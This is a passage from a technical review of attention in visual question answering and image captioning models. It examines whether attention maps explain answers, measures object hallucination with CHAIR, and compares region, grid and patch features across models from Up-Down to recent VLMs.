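The system that won the 2017 VQA Challenge scored 70.3% on the test set, and its closest rival scored 68.1%. It was an ensemble that summed the scores 30 networks, trained from different random starting values, gave each answer. A single network scored 65.7%, less than the 66.7% of an ensemble that used grid features. Each network in the winning ensemble computed its own attention weights, so every answer depended on 30 attention maps, and no single map could account for it.

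### A stovetop and a kitchen

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the model with a photograph and the question "What room are they in?" The attention weights are highest on the stovetop, and the model answers "kitchen." A viewer will naturally conclude that the stovetop produced the answer, since stovetops are found in kitchens.

However, the model might have given this answer anyway. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, describe VQA models that overwhelmingly answer "kitchen" when asked about the type of room, whatever the image shows. The map is consistent with the stovetop raising the score for "kitchen", making no difference to it, or lowering it while other regions raised it.

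### Three regions and one answer

A small invented example shows how the region with the largest weight can lower an answer's score. Suppose that the score $s$ is linear in the pooled vector, so that $s = u^{\top}\hat{v}$ for some fixed vector $u$. Each region then has a value $c_i = u^{\top} v_i$ for that answer, and the score is the weighted average of these values:

$$s = \sum_i \alpha_i c_i$$

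Suppose three regions have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 0.5, 4 and 1. The answer's score is then 0.33 + 0.98 + 0.09 = 1.40. The last two columns show this score after each of two kinds of deletion.

| Region | Attention score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Score if the region is removed and the weights rescaled | Score if its vector is set to zero and the weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
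| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.19 | 1.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.44 | 1.31 |

Region A has two-thirds of the weight, so it would be by far the brightest region on an attention map. When A is removed and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, the score more than doubles, from 1.40 to 3.19. Removing B, which has a quarter of the weight, lowers the score to 0.56. A was therefore lowering the answer's score, and the answer depended mainly on B.

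Part of the reason is that the regions differ in content. B's vector is worth eight times as much to this answer as A's, so B supplies 70% of the score and A only 24%. The attention weight does not measure this value. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes the related point that, in text models, a large weight on a very short vector contributes little to the sum. Vector length does not cause this problem in the Up-Down model, because Teney and colleagues scaled their image vectors to length one, which they found crucial for accuracy. But vectors of equal length can still point in different directions, and the later layers may respond to them very differently.

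Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much direction matters in transformers that process text. If $o$ is the output of an attention head and $v_i$ the vector that token $i$ adds with weight $\alpha_i$, the token's contribution is

$$\text{contribution}_i = \alpha_i \, \frac{\lVert v_i \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cos(o, v_i)$$

The cosine is positive if the vector points broadly the same way as the output and negative if it points broadly the opposite way. Contributions sum to one, as attention weights do, but some can be negative. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token of each text, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contributions, and weights and cosines together accounted for 83%. These are contributions to a layer's output rather than to the model's final answer, so they correct for only part of the difference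 between a weight and its effect.

The rest of the toy result comes from renormalisation. Region A adds a positive amount, 0.33, so it may seem odd that removing it raises the score. But the weights must sum to one, and A's weight has to go to the other regions, most of it to B. In general, removing region $i$ changes the score by

$$\Delta s = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(s - c_i)$$

The sign of the change depends only on whether the region's value is below or above the current average, while the weight determines how much the difference affects the size of the change. For A, the fraction is about 2 and the difference is 0.90, so the rise is 1.79.

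If an experimenter instead replaces A's vector with zeros and keeps the weights fixed, the score falls to 1.07, and A appears to support the answer. Both results are valid, but rescaling the weights compares A with the regions that would take over its weight, while zeroing compares it with a zero vector. Removing a box from the Up-Down model's list rescales the weights, because the other boxes keep their attention scores and the softmax spreads the removed box's weight over them. Any deletion test therefore has to specify what replaces the deleted region.

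The model computes one set of weights and uses it for all 3,129 candidate answers, but a region has a different value for each. Suppose a rival answer in the example has values of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. It scores 1.17 and loses to the original answer, which scores 1.40. Removing B makes the rival win by 1.38 to 0.56, while removing A widens the original answer's lead to 3.19 against 0.50. Region A therefore favours the rival, but a map drawn beside the winning answer would show A as the main evidence for that answer.

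### Overlapping boxes and lost counts

The toy example shows how content and renormalisation can make a box's attention weight differ from its effect. In the full network, the two can also differ because several boxes can contain the same evidence and because the question can influence the answer without the image.

Up-Down features include about 60 boxes per image on average, and many overlap. One box might contain the stovetop, another the whole oven, and a third the oven and the counter. If two boxes have identical vectors and half the weight each, removing one gives all the weight to the other and leaves the pooled vector unchanged. Removing either box alone would then suggest that neither matters.

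The same weighted averaging makes counting hard. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018), in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, imagine a picture of one cat and another picture with two copies of the same cat side by side. In the first picture, the cat's box gets a weight of 1. In the second, each box gets 0.5, so the pooled vector is the same and no later layer can distinguish the pictures. Deleting one of the two cats would change the correct answer from 2 to 1 but could not change the model's answer, although the deleted box had half of the attention.

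Object proposals nevertheless helped most on number questions. Zhang and colleagues point to the detector's separate singular and plural classes, which let a region feature contain some basic information about quantity before averaging. Accuracy on these questions was still 42.8%, far lower than on the others. To improve counting, Zhang and colleagues built a component that computes the number from the overlaps between boxes and from weights that need not sum to one, instead of from the pooled vector.

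An attention map can be accurate even when the model's count is wrong. *Knowing Where to Look?* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) examined two other VQA models that used object proposals. Both placed their weights on the right motorcycles, vehicles or clocks but wrongly answered 1. Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model's failures, which include questions about the number of oranges on pedestals and the number on a bus. They note that the maps in such cases "are often correctly focused." Such a map can help a developer by suggesting that the error arises after the weighting.

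### Answers from the question alone

In the Up-Down model, the question sets the attention weights and also enters the product $f_q(q) \circ f_v(\hat{v})$ directly. Despite this multiplication, the model can make little use of the image. If some elements of $f_v(\hat{v})$ are nearly the same for every image, they act as constants, and the matching elements of $f_q(q)$ pass through to the answer almost unchanged. The learned terms $b$ and $b'$ in the gated tanh layer make such constants easy to produce. For "What room are they in?", the question could favour "kitchen" through these elements whatever the photograph showed, even while the map highlighted the stovetop.

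Experiments suggest that this route matters. *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (2023) reports that a model trained only on questions scored 45.1% on the VQA v2.0 validation set, compared with 65.6% for an Up-Down model. These scores don't show how much the Up-Down model relies on the question when it also has an image.

VQA-CP, a rearranged version of the dataset, gives more direct evidence. The most common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets. For questions about sports, the usual answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Up-Down model scored 62.85% on ordinary VQA v2.0 but 39.49% on VQA-CP. The test images still contain the information needed to answer, so the drop suggests that the model had learned to rely heavily on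 which answers were common for each type of question.

*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) also tests trained models, but without rearranging the data. It keeps each question, replaces the image features with those of a randomly chosen example, and measures the loss of accuracy. If a model scored 60% with the right images and 40% with random ones, the loss would be 20 points. The paper divides this loss by the original accuracy to compare models. It tested several VQA models, including Up-Down, and found that newer, more accurate models tended to rely on the image less than their predecessors. Because the swap replaces every region at once, overlapping boxes cannot hide the effect, but the test also cannot show which region mattered.

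Selvaraju and colleagues masked the features of one region at a time in the Up-Down model, ran the model again and recorded how much the score of its predicted answer changed. They then ranked the regions by this change and compared the result with the ranking by attention weight. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.10. A ranking based on gradients, which estimate how strongly the answer's score responds to small changes in a region's features, had a correlation of 0.48 with the masking results.

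So the attention weights were a poor guide to the effect of removing a box, even in a network where all image information passes through them. The low correlation does not measure how much each cause contributed to the mismatch. Masking one box at a time also understates the importance of an object that several boxes cover, although the gradient measure agreed much better with the results of the same test. The correlation also does not measure how often the most attended box lowers the answer's score, as region A did. Measuring this requires recording the sign of each change.

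## Removing attention from the captioner

For the photograph of the bathroom with a couch, the grid baseline's caption mentioned a toilet that wasn't there, while the Up-Down model's caption did not. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted how often captioners make this kind of mistake, called object hallucination, across thousands of images. They also removed components of the Up-Down captioner one after another and trained each reduced version from scratch. One of those components was the attention mechanism, so the experiment measures how much caption quality depends on having attention weights at all.

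### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach and colleagues' metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), covers the 80 object classes that annotators outlined in the MS COCO images. A list of synonyms assigns words to classes, so "player" counts as a person and "puppy" as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or one of the human captions mentions it. The metric needs both sources because annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave out much of what is in a scene.

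CHAIR has a version per object and a version per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a man and a puppy on a bench, and a model writes "A man and his puppy sit on a bench beside a bicycle and a fountain." The caption mentions four objects from the list: a person, a dog, a bench and a bicycle. Of these, only the bicycle is missing from the photograph, so the score per object is 1/4. The score per sentence is 1, since the only caption contains a hallucination. If a second caption mentions two objects from the list, both present in its photograph, the scores for the pair are 1/6 per object and 1/2 per sentence.

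The fountain is also missing from the photograph, but it does not count because it is not on the list. Because of this restriction, *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a metric without a fixed set of objects. The score per sentence also tends to rise with caption length, because a longer caption has more chances to name an object that is not there. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) reports hallucinated objects in 28% of captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later VLM, when captions were limited to 64 tokens, and in 51% when the limit was 128. The captions in the 2018 study were about nine words long, so its percentages are not comparable with these.

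### Taking the captioner apart

The experiment starts from the Up-Down captioner on grid features, trained with cross-entropy. Each row of the table keeps the changes of the rows above it.

| Version | CIDEr | Captions with a hallucinated object | Object mentions hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid model | 103.4 | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Plain average instead of attention | 99.7 | 14.2% | 9.5% |
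| No spatial features | 81.3 | 25.7% | 17.8% |
| One LSTM instead of two | 80.2 | 25.7% | 18.2% |
| Image supplied only at the start | 85.1 | 23.6% | 15.8% |

Without attention, every grid cell has the same weight at every word, so an attention map for any word would be uniformly grey. The captioner still receives the image, but as one vector that doesn't change from word to word. Removing attention lowers CIDEr by less than 4%.

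The next step does far more damage, although the difference between the two versions is subtle. Both average over the grid cells. Let $a_1, \dots, a_L$ be the cells' vectors and $\varphi$ the learned conversion that prepares them for the LSTMs. The version without attention converts each cell and then averages, while the version without spatial features starts from cells that are already averaged:

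$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \varphi(a_i) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \varphi\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i\Big)$$

If $\varphi$ were linear, converting before averaging would give the same result as averaging before converting. The order can matter when $\varphi$ is non-linear, for instance when it sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose there are ten cells, and one element of the converted vector responds to frisbees. Before negative numbers are set to zero, this element is 4 in the cell with the frisbee and −1 in each of the other nine. Converting first gives an average of 0.4, so a trace of the frisbee remains. Averaging first gives −0.5, which becomes zero, so no trace remains. The name "spatial features" is slightly misleading, because neither version directly records where the frisbee was, although converting first allows $\varphi$ to detect it in an individual cell before the cells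 are averaged.

The last version supplies the image only at the start, which unexpectedly improves the captions again. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that a model without spatial features may overfit to the image vector if given it at every word.

They conclude that the advantage of attention models is "primarily due to access to feature maps with spatial locality," and not to the attention mechanism. The numbers support this as a division of the total gain. The hallucination rate is 14.9 percentage points higher in the version without spatial features than in the full model, and removing attention accounts for 3.4 of those points. It also accounts for 3.7 of the 22.1 points lost in CIDEr. The division cannot be checked by removing spatial features first and keeping attention, because attention needs several vectors to choose from.

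But a rise from 10.8% to 14.2% is an increase of nearly a third, or about 170 more captions that mention something absent across the 5,000 test images. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that many visually impaired people would rather have a correct caption than a complete one, so this would be a real loss for them. CIDEr hardly changed, so someone looking only at that score would have seen little sign of the increase.

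### Grid cells and proposed boxes

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested the Up-Down captioner with its object proposals. After cross-entropy training, 8.3% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 8.4% for the grid version, a difference of roughly five captions across 5,000 images. After CIDEr optimisation, the rates were 10.4% with proposals and 13.6% with the grid.

The grid model's rate is 8.4% here and 10.8% in the removal experiment because the captions were chosen differently. According to the code that Rohrbach and colleagues released, this comparison used beam search with five candidates, while the removal experiment took the most probable word at each step.

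After CIDEr optimisation, the proposal model's rate was 3.2 points lower than the grid model's. Rohrbach and colleagues trained the grid model in one public codebase but used Anderson's own code for the proposal model. The gap may reflect the boxes, the detector's training on Visual Genome, or Anderson and colleagues' own variant of CIDEr optimisation.

*Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) later trained the proposal version in the codebase that Rohrbach and colleagues had used for the grid version. Without beam search, 10.1% of its captions contained a hallucinated object after cross-entropy training, compared with 10.8% for the grid model. After CIDEr optimisation, the proposal version's rate was 11.9%. Proposals therefore probably reduced hallucination a little, but much less than the couch and toilet examples suggest.

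Boxes also showed no clear advantage in a later comparison. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) attached different image encoders to the same text decoder. With region features from the Up-Down model's detector network, 15.9% of captions had a hallucinated object. The rate was 15.8% with a grid encoder that had a similar CIDEr score, and 14.7% with a patch encoder. On images with unfamiliar objects, the rates were 49.0% for region features, 45.2% for the grid encoder and 42.3% for the patch encoder. But the grid and patch encoders were trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of boxes either.

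CIDEr optimisation raised the hallucination rate in both versions of the Up-Down model. This may be because extra words that match the human captions can outweigh a false object in the score. For a photograph of a woman talking on a phone in the 2018 study, a caption that added an invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, against 0.54 for a caption without the bench. Dai and colleagues found the same tendency in several larger models, though not all. In the strongest, OFA Large, the optimisation lowered the rate on MS COCO from 8.9% to 8.1% and raised it only on unfamiliar objects.

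### Errors from word habits

A captioner may invent a fork because something in the picture resembles one, or because "fork" is a likely word after "a plate of food with broccoli and a." Rohrbach and colleagues built two scores to tell these cases apart. For image consistency, they trained a classifier that sees only the image $I$ and gives a probability to each of the 80 object classes. For language consistency, they trained an LSTM that sees only the preceding words and ranks every possible next word. If $H$ is the set of hallucinated object words and $R(w)$ is the rank of word $w$, the released code computes

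$$\text{image consistency} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{w \in H} P(w \mid I), \qquad \text{language consistency} = \frac{|H|}{\sum_{w \in H} R(w)}$$

Three hallucinated words with ranks 1, 3 and 8 give a language consistency of 3/12, or 0.25. The highest score is 1, when every hallucinated word is the language model's first choice for the next word. In the fork example, the language model's top three predictions were "fork," "spoon" and "bowl," while the image classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The fork therefore seems to come from learned word patterns.

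In the removal experiment, the versions that hallucinated less tended to share their errors with the image classifier, and those that hallucinated more tended to share theirs with the language model. The version that receives the image only at the start shows the same shift during training. Its errors first resemble the language model's and later the image classifier's, apparently because it learns to write fluent captions before it learns to use the picture.

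Other details fit this account. The dining table was the most frequently hallucinated object in nearly all the models, often after the word "sitting" or "top." Hallucinated objects came late in the sentence, on average at the sixth of nine words, when the model had more preceding text to use in its prediction. The grid model's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when the test captions contained only pairs of objects that never occurred together in the training captions.

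The two scores do not fully separate the causes, though. The classifier uses the same visual features as the captioners and learned from photographs in which forks lie next to plates, so it can predict a fork from a plate. If a captioner mentions a fork because of the same association, that would count as consistent with the image.

Biten and colleagues tried to weaken such habits directly. They gave the Up-Down captioner a list of object labels along with the region features, and swapped objects in some of the training captions and labels, so that "a person is playing with a dog" could become "a fork is playing with a dog." The labels alone reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 10.1% to 6.4%, and from 11.9% to 5.9% after CIDEr optimisation. Adding the swaps lowered these rates by at most another half a percentage point. Biten and colleagues attribute hallucination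 mainly to objects that often appear together in the training data, but in their results the labels helped far more than the swaps. The labels were correct during training and came from a second detector during testing, so this captioner had information that the original did not.

### What remains when the weights are uniform

Suppose the full captioner writes "frisbee" with a bright spot on the frisbee in its attention map, but would write the same word if all its attention weights were equal. The bright spot then cannot explain why the captioner chose "frisbee" over another word. More generally, an attention map cannot explain the part of an output that stays the same when the attention weights are made uniform. The captioner may still need the frisbee to produce the word, since a uniform average includes the frisbee's cell along with all the others. Wiegreffe and Pinter applied a similar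 check to text classifiers.

By this standard, attention maps can explain little about the average caption, because a captioner without attention weights reached 96% of the full model's CIDEr score. They can explain more about false objects. These results are averages over 5,000 images, so they don't show in which captions the weights were decisive. Explaining a particular word would require making the same comparison for that word.

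Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *More Grounded Image Captioning by Distilling Image-Text Matching Model*, got a compatible result by changing the attention weights instead of removing them. They fed human captions to an Up-Down model and checked, at each object word, whether the box with the highest weight overlapped the annotators' box by more than 0.5. It did for only 19.83% of the words. When they trained the weights on the annotators' boxes, the figure rose to 37.17%, while CIDEr rose only from 57.1 to 58.9. The weights can evidently change a good deal without much effect on the captions' scores.

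Question answering shows a similar pattern. Teney and colleagues replaced the 49 grid cells of their baseline with a single vector for the whole image, which removes attention and spatial features together. Accuracy fell from 59.35% to 56.16%. It fell by 1.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5.0 points on open-ended questions outside the yes/no and number categories. A map of the attention weights could therefore matter more for some kinds of question than others.

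For both removals, the researchers trained each version separately, which limits what the results show about attention as an explanation. A network that never had attention can learn other ways to find the frisbee, so the results measure how much a design gains from attention, not how much one trained model relies on its attention weights. A more direct test would set every attention weight in the finished Up-Down captioner to $1/k$ and run it again. That test could overstate the model's reliance on attention, because the language LSTM would receive averages unlike those in its training, and the caption might get worse for that reason alone.

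Both removals also used grid features. A plain average over proposed boxes differs from one over grid cells because the detector has already discarded much of the background, and an object covered by five boxes counts five times. Bottom-up attention would stay in place even with uniform weights. Removing top-down attention from the proposal model might therefore worsen the result by less than the 3.4 points measured on the grid, but Rohrbach and colleagues did not test this.

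## Replacing object regions with a grid

The 2017 results did not show whether the Up-Down model led because it used boxes or because its detector was trained on Visual Genome. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues separated these two factors by taking grid features from that detector.

### A grid from the same detector

The last block of the detector's ResNet, C5, normally runs once for each proposal, on the 14 by 14 map from region pooling. Jiang and colleagues moved C5 back to its place in an ordinary ResNet, directly after the earlier blocks, and ran it once over the whole feature map. This keeps the same weights but removes the proposals, region pooling and non-maximum suppression. An image of 600 by 1,000 pixels yields a grid of 19 by 32 cells, or 608 vectors.

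They then trained the same VQA model on each kind of feature and tested it on held-out questions from VQA v2.0. Regions scored 64.29% and the converted grid 63.64%. A small loss is unsurprising, since C5 had learned to process resampled cut-outs instead of whole images.

Next, they changed how the detector trains. In the adjusted version, the entire ResNet, including C5, runs over the image first, and region pooling then reduces each proposal to a single (1×1) vector. Two further layers must recognise the object and correct its box from that vector alone. The vector doesn't preserve the layout inside a box, as a 14 by 14 map does. Layout, such as handlebars above wheels, helps the detector recognise a bicycle and find its edges. The change lowered the detector's average precision on Visual Genome from 4.07 to 2.90. Both figures are low, probably because the dataset has 1,600 classes, many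 of them overlapping.

Yet VQA accuracy on the grid rose to 64.37%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to 1×1 pooling, which forces each vector on the feature map to cover all the information about a region by itself. That suits a VQA model, which receives the grid as a list of separate vectors and blends them. The explanation fits the results for region features, which got slightly worse with the adjusted detector.

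| Features | Detector training | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | Visual Genome, 14×14 pooling | 64.29% |
| Regions | Visual Genome, 1×1 pooling | 63.94% |
| Grid | Visual Genome, 14×14 pooling | 63.64% |
| Grid | Visual Genome, 1×1 pooling | 64.37% |
| Grid | None (ImageNet only) | 60.76% |

The grid model's larger number of vectors, 608 against at most 100 regions, does not explain its result. Accuracy with regions stopped improving at around 200 boxes, and the grid model was still slightly more accurate when the region model could also use up to 608.

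The difference in speed was much larger. Answering a question about a new image took 889 milliseconds with regions and 18 with the grid. Selecting the regions took 548 milliseconds and computing their features another 326, while the VQA model took 6. Because region features were slow to compute, researchers usually computed them once and stored them, so the visual network could not learn from the questions. With a grid, Jiang and colleagues could train everything together, from pixels to answers. They started one such model from a network trained only on the tags of 92 million photographs, so its training used no hand-drawn boxes. With an added module that combines information at several resolutions, it scored 66.61% on the official test questions, compared with 66.13% for regions.

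### What the boxes contributed in 2017

The ImageNet grid in the table was also at a disadvantage because its images were 448 by 448 pixels, smaller than the detector's. With images of the detector's size, it scored 61.52%. Larger images therefore added about 0.8 points and Visual Genome training added another 2.9, while switching from the best grid to the best regions changed accuracy by less than 0.1.

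Much of the benefit of Visual Genome came from its attributes. When Jiang and colleagues trained the detector without attribute prediction, accuracy fell to about that of a detector trained on the 80 object classes of MS COCO (62.46%). This makes sense, since many questions ask about colour or material.

The advantage of regions over the grid also disappears in captioning. Jiang and colleagues ran the Up-Down captioner on their own features and got CIDEr scores of 113.9 with regions and 113.8 with the grid.

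The 2017 comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than Anderson and colleagues made. It shows that features from a detector trained on Visual Genome are better than ImageNet features, but not that weighing objects is better than weighing grid cells. The detector did, however, learn from boxes that people had drawn.

Some comparisons end in a tie, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found an advantage for regions in *VinVL*. They trained a larger detector on 2.5 million images from four datasets, and on their VQA test its region features scored 70.6%, against 69.4% for its grid features. The grid figure comes from a single run because the other run failed. Their detector also kept the original layout, with C5 applied to each region, which had lowered the grid's score by 0.65 points in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. Still, the result suggests that regions can retain an advantage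 when the detector is strong.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of boxes matters by combining one detector's boxes with another's network weights. Accuracy was 68.5% with the Up-Down detector's boxes and weights. Replacing only the boxes with those from VinVL raised it to 69.1%, replacing only the weights raised it to 70.3%, and replacing both raised it to 71.3%. The quality of the vectors thus mattered more than where the boxes were.

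The boxes that human annotators had drawn around objects in MS COCO gave only 65.6% with the VinVL weights, well below either detector's boxes. Adding human-marked background areas, such as sky and grass, raised this to 68.1%. Accurate boxes around 80 kinds of object leave out much of what people ask about, and the many overlapping boxes of a Visual Genome detector cover it better.

### Maps with the shape of objects

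Jiang and colleagues also compared the attention maps from region and grid features for the same questions. Region maps tend to cover whole objects or areas, while grid maps often cover only part of the relevant area, such as a portion of a snowfield. Both models could answer well, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that "accurate object detection of individual objects is not crucial for VQA."

The detector draws its boxes before the VQA model receives the question, so a bright rectangle that fits exactly around a dog does not show that the model reasoned about the dog as one thing. Any set of weights over the boxes, even random ones, produces a map made of boxes.

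A patchy grid map isn't evidence against object-based reasoning either, because a bright cell on the dog's ear may carry information about the whole dog. When grid and region models are nearly equal in accuracy, the shape of the bright area mostly reflects how the designers divided the image. To find out whether a model treats the dog as a unit, researchers would need to change the dog in the photograph and record how the answer changes.

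For most of the wrong answers that Jiang and colleagues show, the attention map highlights the right part of the image, as with the Up-Down model's failures.

### Transformers with regions, then with patches

Meanwhile, from 2019, transformers such as ViLBERT, LXMERT and UNITER also used region features. They replaced the single weighted average of the Up-Down VQA model with many layers of attention, in which words and regions exchange information. They first learned from captioned images, for example by filling in hidden words and predicting whether a caption belonged to an image, and then trained further on a task such as VQA. All three received 36 regions per image. Researchers later used LXMERT to test methods of explaining answers.

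OSCAR, and later VinVL, also gave the transformer the names of the detected objects as text, which the Up-Down captioner did not receive. The names make it easier to connect the image with the question, but they also let information about an object reach the answer through the text, which a map of the attention weights on the regions doesn't show.

The larger VinVL detector raised OSCAR's VQA accuracy from 73.16% to 75.95%. Zhang and colleagues also sped up the detector by removing overlapping boxes for all classes together instead of class by class, which should leave fewer near-duplicates, such as separate boxes for "man" and "guy." The time to compute region features on a GPU fell from 0.69 to 0.48 seconds per image. Grid features from the same large network took 0.34 seconds. Part of the speed gap that Jiang and colleagues measured was therefore avoidable.

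Other researchers stopped using object boxes. *Grid-VLP* (2021) argues that a detector can lose important information and that its box selection prevents training the whole system together. The paper reports that a transformer trained on grid features outperformed competitive region-based models on every task tested.

In *ViLT*, Kim, Son and Kim (2021) removed the convolutional network as well. Their model uses a single learned matrix to turn a 384-by-640-pixel image into 240 patch tokens, so the transformer does the visual processing that a detector or ResNet did before. The table gives the VQA accuracies and approximate running times that Kim and colleagues collected. Pixel-BERT, the grid model in the table, uses a convolutional network but no detector.

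| Model | Image input | Time per image | VQA v2.0 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | Regions | 920 ms | 70.55% |
| LXMERT | Regions | 900 ms | 72.42% |
| UNITER | Regions | 900 ms | 72.70% |
| VinVL | Regions | 650 ms | 75.95% |
| Pixel-BERT (large) | Grid | 160 ms | 74.45% |
| ViLT | Patches | 15 ms | 71.26% |

ViLT was about sixty times faster than LXMERT but slightly less accurate on VQA. Kim and colleagues suspected that a detector makes VQA easier to learn because the questions typically ask about objects. These results cannot confirm this, since the models also differ in size, training data and image resolution. On NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs, ViLT scored 76.1% and UNITER 75.8%.

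Patches have since become the usual input. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patch tokens and passes them to a large language model. The attention weights of such a model apply to small squares of the image rather than to objects marked by a detector.

### Proposals as region tokens

Object proposals have returned in some recent VLMs, mainly for tasks that require a location. *From Structure to Synergy* (2026), a survey of visual perception in these models, lists MG-LLaVA, ChatRex and Groma among the models that propose regions. A VLM with patch tokens usually reports a location by writing the coordinates of a box digit by digit, and one wrong digit can make the box inaccurate. If a detector has already drawn the boxes, the model only needs to choose among them.

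*VLM-FO1* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) added this ability to an existing VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A separate detector proposes up to 100 boxes. The VLM's own visual encoder processes the image, as does a second encoder that works at higher resolution and captures finer detail. Region pooling takes each box's features from both encoders and joins them into a vector of 5,888 numbers. The system then adds an encoding of the box's coordinates, which the Up-Down captioner did not receive, and a small network converts the result into a region token that the language model can process like a word.

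Each region token is preceded by an index token that names the region. The language model receives the ordinary patch tokens, then the named regions, then the user's request. If it writes that people are dancing, it can attach the indices of regions 2 and 10 to the word "people," and the program looks up the two boxes. Liu and colleagues first trained only the new parts and kept the VLM fixed, so that the region tokens would fit what the language model already processed. They then trained the language model too, partly on requests for objects that were not in the image, to teach it to reject such requests.

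Liu and colleagues report that VLM-FO1 reached a mean average precision of 44.4 on MS COCO object detection, compared with 17.7 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 42.0 for a standard Faster R-CNN detector. VLM-FO1 averaged 64.6 on eight general benchmarks, almost the same as the original VLM's 64.5. So region tokens greatly improved object detection but made little difference to the model's answers overall. This agrees with the VQA results of Jiang and colleagues, who had expected regions to remain useful for tasks that output regions.

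A model can choose the wrong box even when a suitable one is available. In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) tested small networks that select which of a detector's 300 proposed boxes matches a phrase, using a vector that a fixed VLM computes from the phrase and the image. On RefCOCO and two related datasets, at least 99.8% of the described objects had a suitable box. Selection took 41% as long as having the VLM write coordinates, and on one of the datasets, RefCOCOg, the best selectors were as accurate as the VLM. On photographs with mostly unfamiliar kinds of object, however, the selectors found the right box only 19% to 28% of the time, while the Qwen VLMs' own coordinates were right about 80% of the time. Using a detector meant for objects of any class did not close the gap. Training one selector on such objects raised its accuracy from 24% to 47%, so the failures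 were largely due to what the selectors had learned.

*VGent* (2025) uses proposals differently. The boxes supply the queries, and a fixed VLM's internal vectors supply the keys and values, so each box receives information from the VLM instead of entering it as a token. The system then classifies each box by whether it fits the request.

Regions can also reduce the number of tokens the language model has to process. In *When LLaVA Meets Objects*, Jahagirdar, Bousselham and colleagues (2026) combined 36 averaged patch tokens with one token for the whole image and tokens for detected objects. With 20 object tokens, 57 in all, their model scored 74.8% on VQA v2.0, compared with 78.5% for LLaVA-1.5, which used 576 tokens. Its score was the same with only five object tokens. When they replaced the detected objects with rectangular tiles, the results on two benchmarks barely changed. On POPE, a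 benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present, the version with about 150 tokens scored 86.33 with detected objects and 86.26 with tiles. These tests give little reason to think that the tokens helped because they corresponded to objects.

Khosla, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *RVLM*, made a cleaner comparison by training two VLMs with the same architecture, data and procedure. One used the usual patch tokens, while the other grouped neighbouring patches by colour, using a 2004 method that needs no training and does not identify objects. Across 35 tasks, the region version averaged 83.4 with 773 image tokens and the patch version 82.8 with 985. For the largest images, the region version scored 5.3 points higher with about half the tokens. The gains were largest for judging depth and outlining objects. On ordinary image questions, the region version was slightly worse,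 at 84.4 against 85.2, and on a test with infographics it fell from 79.2 to 74.3, because the grouping sometimes merged small text into the surrounding region.

Khosla and colleagues also tried regions from trained networks and found that grouping by meaning "adds little." Covering the whole image mattered more. One well-known segmentation model left gaps, and a VLM cannot reliably point to a place that none of its tokens represents. A detector that misses an object creates the same problem. A region does not have to match an object exactly, because the language model can combine several regions that belong to one object.

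Named objects have a practical advantage for explaining an answer. A list of 36 boxes is easier to examine than 576 squares, and "remove the couch" is a clearer experiment than "remove patches 211 to 240." But the names can also tempt people to read too much into the attention weights, since a larger weight does not establish a larger effect on the answer. *PixelRefer* (2025) found that answer tokens in a VLM with object tokens attended more to those tokens than to the whole-image tokens at every layer, and concluded from this that the model relies on the object tokens to generate accurate answers. The paper also found, however, that the two kinds of token exchange information in the early layers.

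A region index in a written answer is easier to check than an attention weight. If VLM-FO1 attaches region 2 to "people," anyone can look at the box and see whether it contains a person. This does not show whether the model needed that person for its answer. Deleting the region token would not show it either, because the patch tokens would still represent the same person.

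## Comparing and training attention with human attention maps

A person asked to name the colour of a fire hydrant will look at the hydrant, so it seems natural to compare a model's attention map with the places where people look. Researchers have done this since 2016, and some have also trained models on the human maps. Agreement with human maps, more correct answers, and answers that depend on the right part of the image are separate results that are easily confused. For example, a model that attends to the hydrant but always answers "red" agrees with people's maps, although its answers do not depend on the image.

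### Sharpening a blurred picture

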